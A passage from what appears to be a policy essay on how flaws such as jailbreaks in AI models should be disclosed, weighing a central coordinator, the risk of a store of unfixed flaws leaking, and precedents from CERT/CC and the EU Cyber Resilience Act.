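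**Full detail to a coordinator.** A coordinator that receives the full details can check an explanation, test variants and warn other developers without publishing a method. CERT/CC already does some of this, but it can't make anyone respond, as its note on the two jailbreaks showed. The clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave want would need contracts with developers or a law behind it. They also suggest that participating developers pay for its bounties, which would give those developers some influence over an organisation meant to judge them.

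A central collection of unfixed flaws would be very valuable to attackers. Longpre and colleagues recognise this danger, and FLARE-AI stores no reports by default, but a clearinghouse that tests fixes would have to keep them. Details of a flaw can also leak through the people who receive them, as happened with Kaminsky's DNS flaw in 2008.

The public summary is the easiest part to game, because a developer writing its own could say only "input validation issue." The coordinator should therefore write it and set a date for deciding whether to release the rest. The Cyber Resilience Act offers a partial precedent for handling the details until then. It requires ENISA to ensure that its reporting platform shares information about unfixed flaws only with those who need it. It also requires a national response team that holds back a report to tell ENISA why, and when it expects to pass the report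 on.
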